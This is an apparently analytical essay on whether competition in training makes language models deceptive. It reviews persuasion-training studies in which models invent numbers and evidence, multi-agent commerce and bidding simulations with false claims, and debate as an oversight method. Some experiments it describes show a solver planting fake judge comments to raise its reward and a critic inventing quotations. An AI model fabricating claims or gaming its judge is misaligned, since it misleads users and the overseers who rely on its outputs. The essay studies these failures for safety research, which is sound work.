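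For Qwen's posts in the first experiment, r was 1.66 per cent, so at most 3.3 per cent of the winning drafts could contain an invented number. After training on those drafts, the model invented numbers in 3.97 per cent of its posts, or 4.79 per cent when it also learned from comments. If the model only matches the rate of invented numbers in its examples, selection alone cannot explain rates this high. The model may have learned to add specific-sounding detail more generally, or fine-tuning on any drafts may make it less accurate. The untrained model's measured rate may also have been low by chance.

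El and Zou could have estimated w directly by checking how often drafts with false claims beat drafts without them. Instead they compare average gains with average violations, which do not always rise together. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half after training on winning drafts, but its win rate hardly changed. Llama's social media posts won more often after training, though they contained fewer invented numbers.

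In a test with 49 pairs of product descriptions, real people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), close to the simulated result. This supports using a simulated audience to measure persuasion, but it does not show that people chose the trained model's versions because of the false claims.

### Persuasion without a rival

This training involves very little rivalry. Both drafts come from the same model, which is never given a competitor's message. Its instructions don't mention a competitor either. The contest only determines which draft the model learns from. Training on any kind of audience approval might have the same effect.

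In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to persuade without a rival. Each model plays a prosecutor who has to convince a juror, using a fixed list of evidence from real trials at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. The reward is the rise in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct format. With a juror who started at 10 per cent, Qwen3-4B raised this probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented evidence rose from about one piece per trial to more than six.

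Training can therefore increase fabrication even without a rival. However, a prosecutor's role is adversarial even when no one speaks for the other side. The increase is much larger than in El and Zou's experiment, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror and counted the fabrications, so its errors could affect both results.

Only some of the fabrication was deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the trained models whether invented claims were true, the models labeled more of them true than they had before training, and even more when asked in the middle of the trial.

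To find out whether rivalry adds anything, researchers could train copies of one model on the same products for the same number of updates, changing only how they choose the examples:

- They pick a draft at random, which measures the effect of fine-tuning alone.
- They show the audience one draft at a time and keep those it rates highly, which measures the effect of seeking approval.
- They keep the better of two drafts by the same model, as El and Zou did.
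- They keep drafts that beat a separately trained rival that is also improving.

If false claims increased equally under the last three rules, approval would be enough to explain the increase. If they increased most under the last rule, rivalry would matter too. Neither El and Zou nor Wei and colleagues ran this comparison.

Competition between companies could still be a wider cause, since it gives each company a reason to train its models for sales. El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, and Dafoe and colleagues had similar worries about skills that help agents deceive or coerce. But El and Zou's experiment does not simulate a race, because it trains one model at a time.

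El and Zou also did not test whether the behaviour transfers to other work. They tested each model on new products, candidates or articles in the setting where it had trained. Wei and colleagues went a little further. Their 8-billion-parameter model more than doubled its fabrications when it tried to persuade people to view a house or change their diet. Those are still persuasion tasks, and a stronger test would give the trained model a job that doesn't involve persuasion, such as summarising a report.

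### Rival businesses and bidders

Models can also compete without competitive training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between models that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. It classified 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. About two thirds of these were false claims.

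Many of the false claims may have been careless. All 137 false claims about payments concerned transactions that the sender could have checked in its own bank record. In the main analysis, 131 of the false-claim emails had a reasoning summary, and none of these summaries confirmed an intention to mislead. Misaligned emails became less common over the year, and models that earned more when running a business alone did not send more of them.

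Li and colleagues compared the same models with and without competitors, but only on business results such as profit, which averaged $1,447 with competitors and $3,076 without. The models also deal with suppliers, so comparing how honest they are with suppliers in the two settings would be more informative here.

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested models that rewrote their own instructions after one round of competitive bidding for a contract. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent. But before adapting, the models had already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions, and the study had no control group that revised its instructions without a competitor.

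Ying and colleagues also told some models to favour honest strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract, but it still made more than five distinct deceptive claims per session, compared with under four when it adapted without guidance. It concentrated these claims in fewer turns.

### When harmful choices lose

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose internet memes to post for upvotes. Some of the memes were hateful, false or violent. In a tournament, the three models that chose these harmful memes least often took the top three places. The rules largely explain this result. Harmful memes often had the highest payoff if they stayed up, but moderators removed 30 per cent of them, and their expected payoff was always lower than that of the alternatives.

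When playing alone, the same models chose harmful memes 42.9 per cent of the time on average without pressure, and 57.8 per cent when told that they had to reach a target to survive. In the tournament, the average was 46.3 per cent. The threat of elimination thus seems to have mattered more than the presence of rivals, though the comparison is rough because the tournament also penalised models for posting to the same community at the same time.

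Whether deception wins depends heavily on what happens afterward. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market where buyers discover a product's true quality after paying, and sellers carry a public reputation into later rounds. A better reputation does not always bring an immediate reward, though. In *PieArena*, negotiators with better reputations than their opponents tended to get slightly smaller shares, by about 1.8 percentage points for a typical difference in reputation.

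Developers can also change the reward. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic a model used, and after 200 updates the number of such tactics per trial had fallen by more than half. The models were less persuasive than those trained without the penalty, but first training them on honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini recovered some of the lost persuasiveness. Telling the models which tactics to avoid helped only at first, and teaching them to recognise fabrications barely changed how many misaligned tactics they used.

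Taking rivals out of training could also cause problems. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a negotiating program that was trained without competitors. Its rate of successful deals collapsed when it had to compete for scarce goods.

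## Debate between language models in theory and in experiments

El and Zou's simulated customers had no way to catch a false claim. Debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. The proposal applies the theory of two-player zero-sum games to questions that are not games, so it tests whether that theory transfers as a method.

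### A game with a judge

A debate has four steps:

1. Two copies of a model receive a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. One copy's gain is the other's loss, and both train by self-play to win.

The models in MAD also argue, but only to improve an answer. The debate in this section uses the judge's verdict as the training reward, in the hope that a judge can reward good answers from models that know more than the judge does.

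Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go. A novice cannot tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from it and count the score at the end. In a debate, a judge decides the winner instead of the rules of the game, and a debater may be able to fool the judge. The proposal therefore depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

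### What a second debater adds

For their theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the person with a judge that is a polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, such a judge can decide the questions in P. If one adviser can hand it a solution to check, it can decide the questions in NP. With two debaters, Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". If each makes one statement, Alice can be sure of winning only when

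there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts.

Each further pair of moves adds another "there is" and another "for every". If both debaters play optimally and the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE. One such question is whether the first player can win a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

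A single adviser can also reach PSPACE by answering a series of random questions from the judge. But in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that this works only for problems with an exact mathematical definition. When some steps depend on human judgement, this method fails, but competing debaters can still help.

A small example shows how a debate narrows a long claim. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to state how many lie in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks such a half. They repeat this on the half he picked until one number is left.

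| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and that 15 is not prime. If Alice had claimed six, she could have given true counts at every step, and Bob could not have won by challenging any of them.

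For all numbers of up to 100 digits, about 330 rounds would be enough. But Bob would have to know the true counts, and computing them would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes optimal play, so it does not account for the computation needed to find it. Irving and colleagues hope that self-play will get close enough to optimal, as it did in Go. But the Go program KataGo lost to adversaries trained to beat it, which shows that a program can be very strong at a zero-sum game without playing optimally.

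The judge must also be reliable on the last step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge needs to look at only a small part of the debate, and that part grows with the logarithm of the question's length. Doubling the length therefore adds only a fixed amount of checking. This saves a great deal of human time, but a judge who makes a mistake on one of those few steps can get the whole answer wrong.

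Finally, the judge must be able to check the evidence. For example, a debate about whether a coin landed heads is not useful if nobody reveals the coin.

### Arguments too costly to refute

The narrowing method can fail even when both debaters know that a claim is false. Suppose x is the product of two secret primes with 300 digits each, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. Bob can run a quick test to show that x is not prime, so he knows that some range contains a factor, but he cannot find which one in any reasonable time. If he challenges the wrong range, the debate ends at a number that is not a factor, and Alice wins.

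In this case the judge could run the same quick test, but other arguments may not have one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 proposal, avoids the problem by requiring one debater, Alice, to write out her whole argument. The other debater, Bob, names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater then needs little more computation than solving the task would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

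The steps can include human judgement. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and estimates that three quarters of people would call one of the studies flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them call it flawed. The number of judgements needed does not grow with the length of the argument, as long as small errors in the estimates cannot add up to a large change in the conclusion. However, the method covers only arguments short enough for a person to check in full, given enough time, so it excludes much of PSPACE.

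Prover-estimator debate still narrows the dispute to one part of a claim at a time, but it changes Bob's task. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then chooses a part and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten parts is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob is off by only 10 points, and if she splits that part into ten in the same way, he will be off by about 1 point. Her expected reward is therefore small, even though Bob never finds the false part. Bob needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of parts, so she can present only a few at a time.

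This protocol can also reject correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee success for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. A 1 per cent error rate per study could overturn the conclusion at most 4 per cent of the time. In a chain of ten steps that all have to hold, the same error rate per step could overturn the conclusion at most 10 per cent of the time.

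Even for stable arguments, the guaranteed reward can be tiny. It is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of narrowing, so with ρ = 4 and three levels it is 1/256, while the last round alone can pay up to 1. A learning program could easily miss such a weak signal. (The original theorem also contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.)

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried training models with this protocol on questions about long passages, but found that it did not lead to truthful reasoning. They blame a mismatch between the incentives and what models can learn through training. But their debaters started from a model with only 1 billion parameters, which sometimes failed to give a valid probability. They also trained Bob directly for accurate probabilities instead of with the protocol's zero-sum reward. The failure may therefore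 come more from the model or the set-up than from the protocol.

### Hidden stories and visible problems

Many early experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual design. Two debaters who have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge has not read the story but can see verified quotations from it. Researchers compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

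Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped in this setting. Kenton and colleagues then tested it on mathematics, programming and logic problems that judges could see in full, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, conclude from this work that some of the original benefit came from finding the right evidence. If so, a helpful adviser could also have quoted the passages that helped the judge, and competition was useful mainly because nobody could assume that the adviser was helpful.

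Elasky and colleagues withheld no information from the judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle, another copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the baseline, the same solver defended its answer without a critic. Scores gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

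| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the Qwen3.5-122B gain to 7.3 points. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judges that benefited also checked the critic's objections, while the other two tended to summarise them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a June update, instead says that the judge must be above some threshold of capability. Five pairs of models are too few to decide between these explanations.

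Competition cannot explain these gains. The critic was free to agree with the solver, both could win, and nobody trained either to win debates. The judges that benefited scored within 3 points of the critic's own verdicts, so they had apparently just adopted its better opinion. More text was not enough to produce the gains either, because on the programming problems a second adviser defending a solution did not close the gap. Rebuttals did not help, and the judges that benefited gave the same verdict with or without them 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

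### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was assigned a true statement to defend, and another copy was assigned a false one. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

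People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate, a statistically significant increase, and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after consultancy. But the debate group started lower and, judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

People who watched a debate also always heard the case for the true statement, whereas the single adviser argued for it only half the time. A single adviser who fairly presented both sides might have helped as much. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot separate the effect of competition from the effect of hearing both sides.

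Results with weaker models as judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, a change that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, which is below chance. The better judges already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve with debate.

### Training the debaters

None of these models had been trained to win debates, although self-play training is central to the original proposal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early exception. It used questions about stories and assigned each debater a side.

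The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping those that did best with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. On some programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, because the judge rated some wrong solutions highly. Adding an ordinary critique largely fixed this. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, as a competitive critic would, made no measurable further difference.

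To check whether extra text could explain the benefit, the group also let the solver think for as long as the longest debate. Debate was still better on programming problems and puzzles, but worse on formal proofs. The main comparison used only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small benefit from a more competitive critic.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports full training carried out at Google DeepMind. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash played both Alice, who solved mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each exchange eight times. For example, if six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

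Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without Bob and 74.7 per cent with him, and reached 77.3 per cent when she was trained on the true answers. The gain of two points from adding Bob is small, but the gap widened as training continued. With Bob as the critic, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. Without him, she learned to fool the judge, and her accuracy fell even as her reward rose. By 60 per cent of the way through training, almost all her solutions contained fake comments from the judge or from Bob.

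In preliminary tests, a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than no critic. This is the best evidence that competition itself matters, though Kenton and colleagues give few details. It need not contradict Arcadia Alignment's result. A fixed critic may work until the solver learns to get past it, and picking the best of a few dozen attempts may not be enough to do that.

A zero-sum reward also has the practical advantage of needing only the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues separately rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct conclusion, as a cooperative partner would. This reward requires knowing the true answers, which are missing in the cases where people would want to use debate. Even with the true answers, the critic learned slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions well when it acted as the judge.

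Competition did not make Bob, the critic, honest. The researchers instructed him to confirm correct solutions but rewarded him for defeating Alice, and by late in training he rarely conceded. Without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's work. Letting Alice reply then improved the judge's verdicts and her accuracy, though it had made no difference with the stronger judge.

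### What the theorem predicts about real models

The minimax theorem holds for debates before any judge, including a gullible one. If long critiques impress the judge, writing them is good play, and training that gets closer to equilibrium will produce more of them. Competitive theory therefore transfers to debate as a theory of how to persuade the judge. Persuasion favors true answers only if the judge is reliable on the points that decide the debate, and self-play cannot make the judge reliable.

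The PSPACE theorem describes what a reliable judge could decide if both debaters played optimally. It does not predict how accurate a judge will be with imperfect debaters, or how much a critic will improve accuracy. It also gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find the honest strategy.

The experiments have done little to test the long exchanges that the theorem relies on. To reach PSPACE, a debate needs many moves that each narrow the dispute, as in the prime example. A solution followed by one critique corresponds to only one "there is" and one "for every". In the more successful experiments, judges mostly read one or two short critiques of a problem they could see in full. The experiments found a benefit from a first critique but none from rebuttals, and both results are therefore weak evidence about the theorem.

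A better test would use problems whose full solutions are too long for the judge to read but whose individual steps are easy to check. Researchers could train debaters with two, four and eight moves before the same judge. If the theory holds for language models, longer debates should let the judge decide harder problems, and the advantage should disappear when the judge can no longer check the last step.
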